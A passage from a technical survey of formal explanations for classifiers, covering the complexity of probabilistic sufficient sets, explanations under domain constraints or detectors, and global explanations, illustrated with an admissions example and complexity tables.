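Wäldchen and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether an instance has a probabilistic sufficient set of at most k features. They proved that this problem is NP^PP-complete for Boolean circuits, and therefore for neural networks, for every δ in [1/2, 1). NP^PP is the class of problems that a nondeterministic polynomial-time machine can solve with an oracle for the majority problems in PP.

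The NP in NP^PP comes from choosing the features, and the PP comes from checking the probability for each choice. When δ = 1, the check is in coNP, so the whole problem is in Σ2P. A theorem of Seinosuke Toda implies that NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, including Σ2P. Allowing exceptions can therefore shorten the explanation but, on the usual assumptions, makes the shortest one harder to find.

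The hardness proof starts from a known NP^PP-complete problem called E-MAJ-SAT. The problem is to decide, given a formula and a number k, whether the first k variables can be set so that more than half of the settings of the others make the formula true. For the admissions formula with W and F as the first two variables, the answer is yes, because setting both to + leaves E ∨ G, which is true in three of the four cases.

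An explanation differs from this in several ways, and the proof removes the differences one at a time:

1. **Values.** E-MAJ-SAT allows any values for the first k variables, but an explanation can only use the instance's own. The proof gives each of these variables two copies, one negative in the instance and one positive. Keeping the first copy then means "W is −" and keeping the second means "W is +". Whenever the copies of a variable disagree in a random completion, the classifier's output depends on a coin flip, so these cases cannot tip the majority.
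2. **Threshold.** The proof adds extra features that make the classifier output "yes" with a suitable probability regardless of the formula. This moves the threshold from one half to δ.
3. **Choice of features.** An explanation could spend its k features elsewhere. The proof therefore adds k conditions, each of which holds with probability 3/4 unless the explanation fixes one of two particular features. Neglecting three conditions lowers the probability to at most 27/64, which is below one half, so an explanation can neglect two at most. The proof also replaces each remaining variable with a combination of three copies, so that fixing only two of them gives no information.

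Users rarely care whether a probability is exactly 0.95 or slightly less. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also considered a version with a gap γ, where the answer must be "yes" if some set of at most k features reaches δ and "no" if none reaches even δ − γ. In between, either answer is acceptable. Random sampling can then replace exact counting. With a gap of 0.05, 879 random completions are enough to judge one set correctly with probability at least 2/3, regardless of the number of features, and repeating the test makes errors rare. This reduces the PP part to BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

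However, sampling does not help with choosing the features. Even with the gap, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest unless P = NP, where d is the number of features and α is any constant above 0. Returning all d features already comes within a factor of d, so this result rules out almost any useful guarantee. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof for the version without a gap.

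The construction turns any formula into a classifier that outputs "yes" if the formula is true or if every feature on a long separate list is positive. Each variable of the formula becomes a group of features and counts as true only if every feature in the group is positive. In the instance to explain, all features are positive.

Suppose the formula has 20 variables and δ = 0.9, so each group has eight features. If some assignment makes the formula true, an explanation can fix just the groups of its true variables, at most 160 features. Each of the other groups has only a 1/256 chance of being entirely positive, so the remaining variables are very likely to all be false, as the assignment requires. But if no assignment makes the formula true, only the separate list can produce a "yes". If even one feature on that list is left unfixed, the probability drops to at most 1/2, so an explanation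 has to fix the entire list. Since the list can be far longer than 160, even a rough approximation of the smallest set would reveal whether the formula can be true.

These are worst-case results, and Wäldchen and colleagues stress that they do not make the task impossible in practice. Macdonald and colleagues developed a heuristic for neural networks that gives each pixel a relevance score between 0 and 1 instead of deciding whether to keep it. It estimates how much the network's output would vary if pixels with lower scores were randomized more, and adjusts the scores to keep both this variation and their total low. The heuristic outperformed established methods on two image datasets, especially when only a few pixels counted as relevant, but it has no guarantee.

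### Decision trees lose their advantage

Counting completions is easy for a decision tree, so the PP part of the difficulty disappears. Arenas and colleagues proved that finding a smallest probabilistic sufficient set is still NP-hard for every fixed δ, which is not very surprising because the problem was already NP-hard at δ = 1.

Their result on subset-minimal sets, which contain no smaller set that also reaches δ, is more unexpected. At δ = 1, deletion quickly finds one for a tree. When δ is part of the input and can be below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can do so unless P = NP. The proof uses formulas whose clauses have at most two literals, with some variables already set. Arenas and colleagues show, by a reduction from the clique problem, that it is NP-hard to decide whether at least one of the set variables can be left to a coin flip without lowering the expected number of true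 clauses. They then build a tree whose probability of "yes" is the expected share of true clauses. They left open whether finding a subset-minimal set is still hard for a fixed δ, such as 0.95.

The table compares the smallest strict reasons with the smallest probabilistic sets:

| Model | Smallest strict reason | Smallest probabilistic sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Σ2P-complete | NP^PP-complete |
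| Decision trees | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Perceptrons | P | not in polynomial time unless exact counting is easy |

Approximation is also hard for trees. Kozachinskiy showed in 2023 that, unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor of d^(1−α).

Repeated deletion finds a subset-minimal set for any monotone tree. Both problems are also tractable if each subtree shares only a small, fixed number of features with the rest of the tree. An algorithm can then work up from the leaves, trying every way of keeping or dropping the shared features.

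### Larger sets for black-box models

Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results by relaxing the problem in two ways. Their algorithm can fail on a small share of instances, and they compare the size of its explanation with an average for the whole classifier instead of the smallest sufficient reason for that instance. This average, called the certificate complexity, is the mean size of the smallest strict sufficient reason over all instances. For the admissions classifier it is 2.125, because the smallest reason has two features for fourteen of the sixteen applicants and three for the other two.

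The algorithm uses an imaginary decision tree that approximates the classifier. The full tree could be far too large to build, so the algorithm builds only the path that the instance follows. At each step, it estimates noise sensitivity, the probability that the class changes when each feature has a small chance of being redrawn at random, and adds the feature that would lower this sensitivity the most if fixed. Finally, it samples to test whether the features on the path preserve the decision often enough, and returns nothing if they do not.

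Choosing features this way solves the earlier problem with anchors. When the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is positive, fixing either of them roughly halves the noise sensitivity, while fixing an irrelevant feature has no effect. The algorithm therefore picks these two features first.

The size of the explanation is at most polynomial in the certificate complexity, the inverse of the permitted error and the inverse of the permitted share of failures, regardless of the total number of features. But the polynomial has such high powers that if the permitted error and share of failures are both 10 percent, the proof bounds the depth of an approximating tree only by a number on the order of 10¹⁸ or more, and the bound on the explanation's size is larger still. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a short explanation for any real classifier, though the algorithm may well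 find one. The proof also requires yes/no features and a uniform distribution.

### Sets that cannot lose any single feature

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead weakens the requirement of minimality. A locally minimal set reaches δ, but removing any one feature would bring it below δ. Removing several at once might still leave a set that reaches δ, as in the example where the empty set qualifies.

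The algorithm deletes features one at a time, checking that the probability stays at least δ. It runs in polynomial time for decision trees and other compiled forms that allow fast counting. Fast counting is also necessary in general, because an algorithm that quickly found locally minimal sets for every δ could be used to test whether the empty set is enough at each δ, and so to count the inputs the classifier accepts. The method therefore does not extend in this exact form to forests or neural networks.

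The published algorithm tries to remove each feature only once. For the applicant without work experience, the order F, E, G, W would end in FEG, which is not locally minimal at δ = 0.75. Izza and colleagues, in their experiments on trees, first sort the features by how much removing each one would reduce precision. Here that would remove ¬W first and lead to a set of two features.

They tested the algorithm on decision trees for several datasets, with up to 500 instances each, and compared it with anchors at the default threshold of 95 percent. The table gives average numbers of features, with anchors sampling from a uniform distribution:

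| Dataset | Tree path | Locally minimal, δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 | Anchor | Precision of anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 93.7% |
| kr-vs-kp | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| letter | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 66.3% |
| spambase | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 65.3% |
| texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 31.6% |

Allowing exceptions shortened the average explanation by two thirds for spambase but barely at all for letter. Requiring only local minimality made little difference, because at least 96 percent of the sets were also subset-minimal for every dataset and threshold. The smallest possible sets were shorter by at most 0.2 features on average. A solver took up to 18 seconds on average to find those, while deletion took about a hundredth of a second.

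Anchors did much worse on most datasets and often fell far short of their own threshold. But the comparison favours the exact method because it uses the tree's structure, while anchors treat the model as a black box. Izza and colleagues also ran anchors on the original training data but measured their precision under the uniform distribution, so those results show little about how precise the anchors were for realistic inputs.

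The approach also shortened explanations for naive Bayes classifiers. On the mushroom dataset, strict reasons averaged 10.7 features. When Izza and colleagues aimed for at most seven features, the average fell to 6.5 at δ = 0.98 and 3.8 at δ = 0.90.

### A flexible threshold for linear models

Subercaseaux and colleagues relax the threshold. They argue that a bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95 percent of similar applicants would hardly object to one that holds for 94.9997 percent. Their (δ, ε) definition therefore includes any set that is a smallest probabilistic sufficient set for some level δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε.

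This makes the problem tractable for perceptrons. If every open feature is equally likely to be + or −, the best k features to fix are the k that contribute most to the decision, as for strict reasons. The only remaining difficulty is estimating probabilities near the threshold. The algorithm therefore chooses the threshold δ* at random from the permitted range, so that the true probabilities are unlikely to be very close to it. It then uses binary search and sampling to find how many of the top features must be fixed.

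In the admissions perceptron, the order for the applicant without work experience is G, F, E, ¬W, with F and E tied. Fixing the first feature gives a probability of 5/8, fixing the first two gives 3/4, and fixing the first three gives 1. Suppose δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, so δ* lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The algorithm returns GF if δ* is at most 0.75, and GFE otherwise. Two people who ask the same question about the same decision can therefore get explanations of different lengths.

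The running time grows almost linearly with the number of features, but it also grows with 1/(ε²γ²), where γ is the permitted chance of failure. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each step of the binary search requires more than 100 million samples. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that this is already a lot of computation. The relaxation does not help for decision trees, because Kozachinskiy's result rules out an efficient algorithm for them even with a flexible threshold.

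If the features are independent, every locally minimal set for a perceptron is also subset-minimal, even if some features are more likely to be positive than others.

### The answer depends on the assumed distribution

A strict reason holds for every completion, however common each one is. A probabilistic set requires an assumption about how common the completions are, and different assumptions give different explanations. The table shows the probability of admission for the applicant without work experience under three distributions. The first treats all combinations as equally likely. In the second, each open feature keeps the applicant's own value with probability 0.9. The third uses the shares of applicants in the original naive Bayes model.

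| Features fixed | Uniform | Close to the applicant | Naive Bayes model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.5% | 75.4% | 29.7% |
| G | 62.5% | 82.9% | 79.5% |
| F, E | 75.0% | 91.0% | 83.9% |
| ¬W, F, E | 50.0% | 90.0% | 24.0% |
| F, E, G | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At δ = 0.8, the smallest set has three features under the uniform distribution, one under the second distribution and two under the third. Adding ¬W to F and E lowers the probability by one to about sixty percentage points, depending on the distribution. In the naive Bayes model, an applicant without work experience probably lacks the GPA too.

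The uniform distribution makes proofs easier, but few real populations resemble it. The hardness results also hold in any more general setting that includes it, but some of the efficient algorithms do not work there. For example, the method for perceptrons can select the wrong features if some features are more common than others. If 99 percent of applicants had the GPA and the other features were still evenly split, fixing G would give a probability of 62.5 percent and fixing F about 74.5 percent, although G has the larger weight.

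Koriche and colleagues use a family of distributions like the second one. An instance that differs from x on h features has probability proportional to e^(−σh), where the user chooses σ. At σ = 0 the distribution is uniform, and at σ ≈ 2.2 each feature keeps its value with probability 0.9.

Their explanations also give each selected feature a weight, which makes them more informative than a list of features. At most k weights can be nonzero, and the weighted values must add up exactly to the model's output for the instance. For example, if a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8 percent, an explanation with two features might attribute −3 points to the customer's low debt and +11 to a short credit history. The relevance error is the expected discrepancy between the model's output for this customer and its outputs for random instances with the same weighted sum.

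Minimizing the relevance error is still NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues instead minimize the fidelity error, the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output, which is easy to estimate by sampling. They proved that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. With seven features, this factor is 128 for the uniform distribution but only about 2.1 at σ ≈ 2.2. The bound is therefore useful mainly near the instance.

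In experiments, both an exact solver and a faster approximate algorithm had consistently lower relevance error than LIME. The solver could not prove its answers optimal on the largest datasets, but the approximate algorithm remained fast. The drawback of the weights is that they describe the instance more loosely, since changes in two features can cancel out and leave the weighted sum the same.

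## Excluding impossible inputs, 2021 to 2026

A strict sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together. A sufficient reason for some decision may still be "the patient takes A and does not take B", although every real patient who takes A meets the second condition. Gorji and Rubin use this example to argue that ignoring dependencies between features can make reasons longer than necessary. Probabilistic reasons give rare inputs less weight, and neighbourhood-restricted reasons only have to hold for nearby inputs. Gorji and Rubin instead exclude only the inputs that cannot occur, and keep the strict guarantee for all the others.

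### Leaving the classifier undefined on impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin treat the classifier as a partial function, undefined on inputs that break a known constraint, much as McCluskey treated circuits in 1956. A set of feature values is then sufficient if every possible input that contains it gets the same class.

Suppose everyone who passes the entrance exam also has the expected GPA. Four of the sixteen rows in the admissions table then describe impossible applicants, those with E at + and G at −. For the applicant with all four qualities, the sufficient reasons used to be WG, WFE and FEG. With the constraint, they are WG, WE and FE:

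- WE is enough because anyone with the exam has the GPA, so the applicant also has W and G.
- FE is enough because the applicant must also have F, E and G.
- FEG and WFE still guarantee admission, but they are no longer minimal because both contain FE.

Excluding impossible inputs can also shorten reasons for rejection. For the applicant who has W and F but neither E nor G, the sufficient reason was ¬E¬G. Now ¬G is enough, because an applicant without the GPA cannot have passed the exam.

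The new reasons are never less general than the old ones, because excluding impossible inputs can only remove counterexamples. Every set that was sufficient before is still sufficient, so each old reason either remains minimal or contains a shorter new one.

Existing algorithms can find the new reasons after a small change to the classifier. To explain an admission, one counts every impossible applicant as admitted. This gives the function "the constraint implies the classifier", which here is WG ∨ WE ∨ FE ∨ E¬G. The last term describes only impossible applicants, so it never explains a real decision. Counting impossible applicants as rejected instead gives WG ∨ FEG, which brings back the longer reason, FEG.

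Gorji and Rubin tested the method on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. They encoded each category, such as an age group, as a separate yes/no feature, so the constraint is that each patient belongs to exactly one age group. For one patient, the path through the tree has five conditions, and the only sufficient reason without the constraint has four. Two of the four are "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". With the constraint, "in age group 1" can replace both, leaving three conditions. But the reason with four conditions is still minimal, and it applies to more patients. Gorji and Rubin return both reasons, since choosing between them requires preferring either brevity or generality.

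Constraints can also increase the number of reasons. For a decision tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards, one winning board has 8 sufficient reasons without constraints. It has 11 if no square can hold both marks, and 46 if the players must also take turns.

FEG shows that a reason can be minimal under one set of constraints but not under another. *ReasonX* (2026) therefore does not require minimality in its system for combining explanations of decision trees with further constraints. As of November 2026, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* still lists domain constraints as an extension of sufficient reasons, not as part of the basic definition.

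### Comparing reasons by coverage

The constraint shortens the reasons in the admissions example, but it also introduces a redundant one. WE is a correct reason, but anyone with W and E also has G, so WG explains every admission that WE explains. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, compare reasons by coverage, the set of possible instances to which a reason applies. Of the twelve possible applicants, WG covers four and WE covers two of those four. FE also covers two, but WG does not cover one of them because that applicant has no work experience.

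A coverage-based reason is a sufficient set whose coverage is not strictly contained in that of another sufficient set for the same decision. This definition excludes WE but keeps WG and FE. It also keeps FEG, which covers the same applicants as FE, so Cooper and Amgoud also require minimality, which excludes FEG. Two minimal reasons can still have the same coverage, as WG and WE would if the GPA also guaranteed the exam. A third version of the definition keeps only one reason from each group with the same coverage.

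Coverage also excludes reasons based on features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier admits everyone with the GPA and uses no other feature. Under the constraint, everyone who passes the exam has the GPA, so passing the exam is also a minimal sufficient reason for admission. But the GPA covers everyone who passed the exam and others too, so only the GPA remains as a reason.

The number of such superfluous reasons can be very large. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier outputs the value of its last feature, which is positive exactly when at least half of the others are. If there are 21 features and all are positive, any ten of the first twenty guarantee the decision, which gives 184,756 superfluous reasons. Comparing the reasons by coverage eliminates all of these and leaves only the last feature.

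However, selecting reasons by coverage favours general reasons over short ones. For the head-injury patient, it rules out the reason with three conditions, because the one with four covers all the same patients and others too.

### The cost of taking constraints into account

The deletion algorithm cannot find coverage-based reasons, because it only removes features and improving a reason may require replacing one. It stops at WE, since dropping either feature leaves an insufficient set, but reaching WG requires replacing E with G.

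Cooper and Amgoud's algorithm therefore searches for a sufficient set with strictly greater coverage, switches to it, and repeats until no such set exists. Any such set can contain only features of the instance that the current set guarantees. WE guarantees W, E and G, so the search can find WG. WG guarantees only W and G, and neither is sufficient alone, so the search stops. Each switch reduces the number of guaranteed features, so there are at most as many rounds as features.

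Each round is hard because confirming that a reason has no better rival requires showing that every rival set either has a counterexample or covers no more than the reason does. Cooper and Amgoud proved that this check is Π2P-complete. Finding an ordinary sufficient reason takes about as many checks, but each is only a coNP problem, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy.

Constraints can make explanations harder to find even when their coverage isn't compared. In *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) proved that finding one sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-hard under arbitrary constraints, even if the tree has a single test. Suppose the tree admits applicants with the GPA and rejects the rest. The empty set is then the sufficient reason for an admission exactly when the constraints rule out every applicant without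 the GPA. Checking whether they do may require solving an arbitrary logical formula.

Many constraints are much simpler than this. A decision tree for loans might test whether income is at least $40,000 at one node and at least $30,000 at another. An income that passes the first test must also pass the second. Ignoring this can produce a necessary reason under which an applicant would have to earn at least $40,000 but less than $30,000. The constraint involves only two literals, as does "the exam implies the GPA". If all the constraints have this form, every explanation task that takes polynomial time for an unconstrained tree still takes polynomial time.

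For rules where several conditions together imply another, such as "a rectangle that is also a diamond is a square", finding one sufficient or necessary reason still takes polynomial time, but finding a shortest necessary reason becomes NP-hard. *Theories*, a documentation page for the explanation tool PyXAI, describes how the tool can derive constraints from feature types and use them for both kinds of reason.

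### Learning constraints from data

Experts may not know all the constraints or may not have written them down. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract them from training data as if-then rules without exceptions, such as "husbands are married". They add these rules to the solver's description of the classifier so that the solver cannot return an impossible input as a counterexample.

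The rules also affect necessary reasons, because a change now has to lead to a possible input. For the applicant with all four qualities, the constraint on the exam and the GPA leaves three of the five necessary reasons: WF, WE and EG. WG and FG are no longer necessary reasons because an applicant can't lose the GPA and keep the exam. The duality theorem still holds, so the three that remain are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons WG, WE and FE.

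In general, constraints make sufficient reasons shorter and necessary reasons longer. Yu and colleagues describe a decision list that predicts a low income for a separated man with no family at home. Changing his status to "married" would alter the prediction, but their rules exclude married men outside a family, as well as unmarried husbands. His marital status and his relationship to the household therefore have to change together. The table shows the average sizes of the smallest reasons for decision lists on four datasets:

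| Dataset | Features | Sufficient, no rules | Sufficient, with rules | Necessary, no rules | Necessary, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 65 | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| compas | 16 | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| lending | 35 | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| recidivism | 29 | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Without the rules, changing one feature could overturn almost every decision. Many of those changes would have produced a person who cannot exist under the rules.

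The rules also improve the measured accuracy of other explanation tools. For boosted trees, the share of correct explanations rose from 38 to 61 percent for LIME, from 73 to 94 percent for SHAP and from 14 to 73 percent for anchors. Many of their apparent errors therefore depended on inputs that the rules exclude.

The guarantee now covers only cases that satisfy the rules. On test data, the average rule held for about 99 percent of cases, but the method extracts roughly 2,000 rules per dataset, so a new case could easily break one of them. Such a case could match a sufficient reason and still get a different class. Yu and colleagues therefore drop the rules one at a time to find a minimal set that an explanation depends on, so that a person can check whether those few rules are plausible.

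### Using a dataset instead of the input space

Instead of using rules, one can let the dataset define which inputs count. Cooper and Amgoud call a set of feature values sufficient in this sense if every instance in the dataset that contains it has the same class. This is equivalent to a constraint that allows only the inputs in the dataset.

Checking a set now takes one pass through the data, even if the classifier is a neural network whose workings are unknown. Finding a minimal reason takes on the order of mn² steps for m instances and n features, or m²n² with coverage. With 10,000 instances and 50 features, that is about 25 million steps without coverage and 250 billion with it. Both are polynomial, but the second could be slow in practice.

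However, these reasons may fail for inputs outside the dataset, and can even contradict one another. Suppose a dataset of animals includes mice and eagles but no platypus. "It feeds its young with milk" may explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two reasons guarantee opposite classes for it. Cooper and Amgoud call reasons coherent if those for different classes never apply to the same possible input. Reasons computed from a dataset can lack this property, which sufficient reasons computed over the whole input space always have.

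Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui proved in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) that no method based on a dataset can always provide a reason, make every reason minimal for the dataset, and guarantee coherence all at once. In a small example, three instances belong to different classes, and each has exactly one of three qualities. The minimal reason for an instance's class is either the quality it has or the absence of the other two. If two instances are explained by the qualities they have, an input with both qualities matches reasons for two different classes. If two are explained by absences, an input with none of the qualities does the same. At least two of the three instances must have the same kind of reason, so coherence fails.

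A method can have any two of the three properties. Earlier methods gave up either coherence or the guarantee of finding a reason. Amgoud and colleagues introduced the first methods that keep both and accept longer reasons. In the small case, giving all three feature values for each instance avoids contradictions. One of their methods uses a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the classifier, and finds explanations in polynomial time.

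### Adding a detector of unusual inputs

For images, neither a list of rules nor a dataset describes the realistic inputs well. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) analyzes a classifier paired with a detector, a second model that accepts an input if it resembles the data of interest. A set of features is sufficient if every input that contains it and that the detector accepts gets the same class. This is Gorji and Rubin's definition with a learned model as the constraint.

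In their example, a decision tree distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. Filling in the free pixels might produce part of a cat, and the tree's output for such an image should not affect the explanation. But recognizing every realistic image of a 0 or a 1 may be much harder than telling the two digits apart, so the detector of realistic images may have to be a neural network even though the classifier is a small tree.

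Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, explaining the pair is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. To see why, take any network and an input x. Let the classifier say "yes" only to x, and let the detector accept x and every input that the network puts in a different class from x. A set of x's features is then sufficient for the pair exactly when it is sufficient for the network. The table shows how a neural-network detector changes the complexity for simpler classifiers:

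| Question | Decision diagram alone | Diagram with detector | Perceptron alone | Perceptron with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete | P | Σ2P-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

With the detector, both classifiers are as hard to explain as a neural network. If a classifier is already a neural network, adding the detector does not change the complexity class.

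Excluding impossible inputs may not make reasons harder to compute if the detector is as simple as the classifier and the two can merge into one model of the same type. Decision trees can merge this way. In the admissions example, the detector tree tests E and, if it is positive, tests G. To explain an admission, the merged tree has "admit" at the leaf for "exam but no GPA" and a copy of the admissions tree at each of the other leaves. The result is an ordinary decision tree whose size is at most about the product of the two original sizes. Neural networks can also merge with detectors that are neural networks.

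Amir and colleagues make the same claim for free binary decision diagrams, but it cannot hold for all of them unless P equals NP. If each occurrence of a variable in a logical formula gets its own feature, one small diagram can check that every clause is true, and another can check that all copies of each variable agree. Some input satisfies both exactly when the formula can be true, so a fast way to merge the diagrams would give a fast way to solve an NP-complete problem. Merging is fast if both diagrams test the features in the same order.

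A single perceptron cannot represent the result of merging a perceptron with even the simple detector for the exam and the GPA. In the merged function WG ∨ WE ∨ FE ∨ E¬G, gaining the GPA changes the result from "admit" to "reject" for someone with only the exam, and from "reject" to "admit" for someone with only work experience. A single weight for G cannot produce both changes. Amir and colleagues proved that finding the minimum change for a perceptron whose detector is also a perceptron is NP-complete. As with the earlier pair of linear models, the two perceptrons can together require an exact total, which makes this a version of the subset-sum problem.

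These results take the detector as given, although building an accurate one is difficult. Amir and colleagues suggest treating it as an approximation of the realistic inputs. The explanation may then be longer than necessary if the detector accepts an unrealistic image, and if it rejects a realistic one, the classifier may give that image a different class even though it matches the sufficient reason.

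## From single decisions to whole classifiers, 2024 to 2026

A rejected applicant wants to understand one decision, but a regulator or a developer may want to know how the classifier treats everyone. Researchers call an explanation of a whole classifier global. A global explanation can be a set of features whose values determine the class of every instance, or a condition that either guarantees a particular class or holds for every member of that class. In the admissions example, determining everyone's class takes all four features, but W and G together guarantee admission.

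### Features that settle every instance

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study sets of features that are sufficient for every instance at once. A set is globally sufficient if any two instances that agree on it have the same class. In the admissions tree, the path W, G ends in "admit" and the path W, ¬G, ¬F ends in "reject". The two paths disagree only on G, so every globally sufficient set must contain G. Similar pairs of paths show that it must also contain W, F and E.

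One decision can have hundreds of thousands of sufficient reasons, but a classifier has only one subset-minimal global sufficient set. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and instances x and z agree on the features that S and T share. Take a third instance that copies x on S and z everywhere else. It has the same class as x, because they agree on S, and the same class as z, because they agree on T. So x and z have the same class, and the shared features are sufficient on their own. If S and T were two different minimal sets, their shared features would form a smaller sufficient set, so neither would be minimal.

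The deletion algorithm therefore ends with the same set whatever order it tries the features in, and that set is also the smallest. It contains exactly the features that, when changed alone, would change the class of at least one instance.

The duality between sufficient and necessary reasons also has a global form. A global sufficient set must share a feature with every necessary reason of every instance. The applicant who lacks only the GPA has W, F and E as single-feature necessary reasons, and the rejected applicant with only W and F has G, so the set needs all four. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the necessary reasons {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, whose smallest hitting set is {2, 4}, but no classifier with yes/no features can have exactly these reasons. If changing features 1 and 2 together alters the class, changing them one after the other must alter it at one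 of the two steps, so {1} or {2} alone is a necessary reason for some instance. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, but with yes/no features it only requires collecting the single-feature necessary reasons.

The theorem has a counterpart for sets of features that can overturn every decision. Such a set must share a feature with every sufficient reason of every instance. {W, G} is one such set, because the classifier admits everyone who has both features and rejects everyone who has neither. Minimal sets need not be unique, and {W, F, E} and {F, E, G} are also minimal.

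The table compares the computational complexity of questions about one instance (local) and all instances (global). A feature is globally redundant if it doesn't matter for any instance, and globally necessary if changing it always alters the class. The global count is the average share of completions that keep the class.

| Question | Diagrams, local | Diagrams, global | Perceptrons, local | Perceptrons, global | Networks, local | Networks, global |
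|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient set | P | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | Σ2P-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is a feature redundant? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π2P-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is a feature necessary? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

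For diagrams and networks, the smallest sufficient set of features is easier to find for the whole classifier than for a single decision, because the whole classifier has only one minimal set. For a network, one verification query per feature is enough, to check whether two inputs that differ only on that feature can have different classes.

Perceptrons show the opposite pattern. Suppose three features add 3, 5 and 8 to a total, a fourth adds 1, and the answer is "yes" if the total is at least 12. For a given instance, addition is enough to check whether the first three features determine the class. For them to determine it for every instance, no subset of 3, 5 and 8 may sum to 11, because the class would then depend on the fourth feature. Here 3 and 8 do. With many large numbers, this check is the subset-sum problem. As in other results based on that problem, the check is hard only when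 the weights have many digits.

The results for diagrams need a qualification. The paper's method goes through pairs of leaves and checks whether the paths to an "admit" leaf and a "reject" leaf always disagree on some feature in the set. This works for trees, where each leaf has one path, but a leaf of a free diagram can have exponentially many. The entry for global counting cannot hold for all free diagrams unless P equals NP. Any two free diagrams can be joined into one that first tests a new feature and then continues to one or the other. If every feature except the new one is fixed, the global count reveals how often the two original diagrams disagree. It is easy to count how often each outputs "yes", so one could then calculate how often both do. But deciding whether two free diagrams ever output "yes" on the same input is NP-complete.

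It is therefore safer to read the global results as holding for trees. Huang and colleagues had already shown that, for trees, testing whether a feature is relevant to a single decision is in P, so the global question has no advantage for testing relevance, though it still has one for smallest sets.

A global sufficient set is also not very informative. It leaves out only features that the classifier effectively ignores, so it often contains nearly every feature, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* points out.

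### Conditions tied to one class

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, start from a class instead of a set of features. A global necessary condition for a class is one that every instance of the class meets. If "the applicant is male" is such a condition for the class "loan approved", the classifier approves only men, which reveals a bias. A year later, in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, they studied global sufficient conditions, which guarantee the class for every instance that meets them.

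Their conditions are lists of requirements joined by "and". Each requirement gives a feature a value, or makes two features equal or unequal. In one example, a bank approves every applicant who has stable employment and whose debt status equals their credit history. The equality holds for someone with no debt and a poor credit history, and for someone with debt and a good one, so equalities provide a limited form of "or". With unrestricted use of "or", a condition could list every member of the class, which would be exact but unreadable.

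In the admissions example, "W = 1 and G = 1" guarantees admission. The classifier admits some applicants without W and some without G, so neither is necessary. Every admitted applicant has W or F, but the language cannot express this condition. The only necessary conditions it can express are ones that every applicant meets, such as W = W. At the stricter threshold of 0.60, the classifier becomes WG ∨ FEG, and "G = 1" becomes necessary for admission.

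A useful necessary condition excludes as many instances as possible, and a useful sufficient condition covers as many as possible. One way to compare conditions is to count the instances that meet each one. The other is to rank one condition above another only if it covers all the same instances and more.

For necessary conditions, both orderings select the same strongest conditions. Joining two necessary conditions with "and" gives a necessary condition at least as strong as either, so all the strongest ones describe the same set of instances. Sufficient conditions cannot be merged this way, because merging them would require "or". The admissions classifier has ten maximal sufficient conditions by inclusion, counting conditions that cover the same applicants as one. WG covers four applicants and each of the other nine covers two, so only WG is maximal by count. The nine include WFE, FEG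 and "F = 1, E = 1 and W ≠ G", which describes first-time applicants with the exam and exactly one of the other two qualities.

The next table combines the results of both papers. L contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with only enough memory for a few counters or positions in the input. NL is the version of L in which the algorithm may guess. Both are contained in P. DP combines one NP question with one coNP question. "In" means the problem belongs to the class but may be easier.

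| Problem | Perceptrons | Decision diagrams | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a condition necessary? | in L | NL-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is it a minimal necessary condition? (either ordering) | in L | NL-complete | DP-complete |
| Is a condition sufficient? | in L | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
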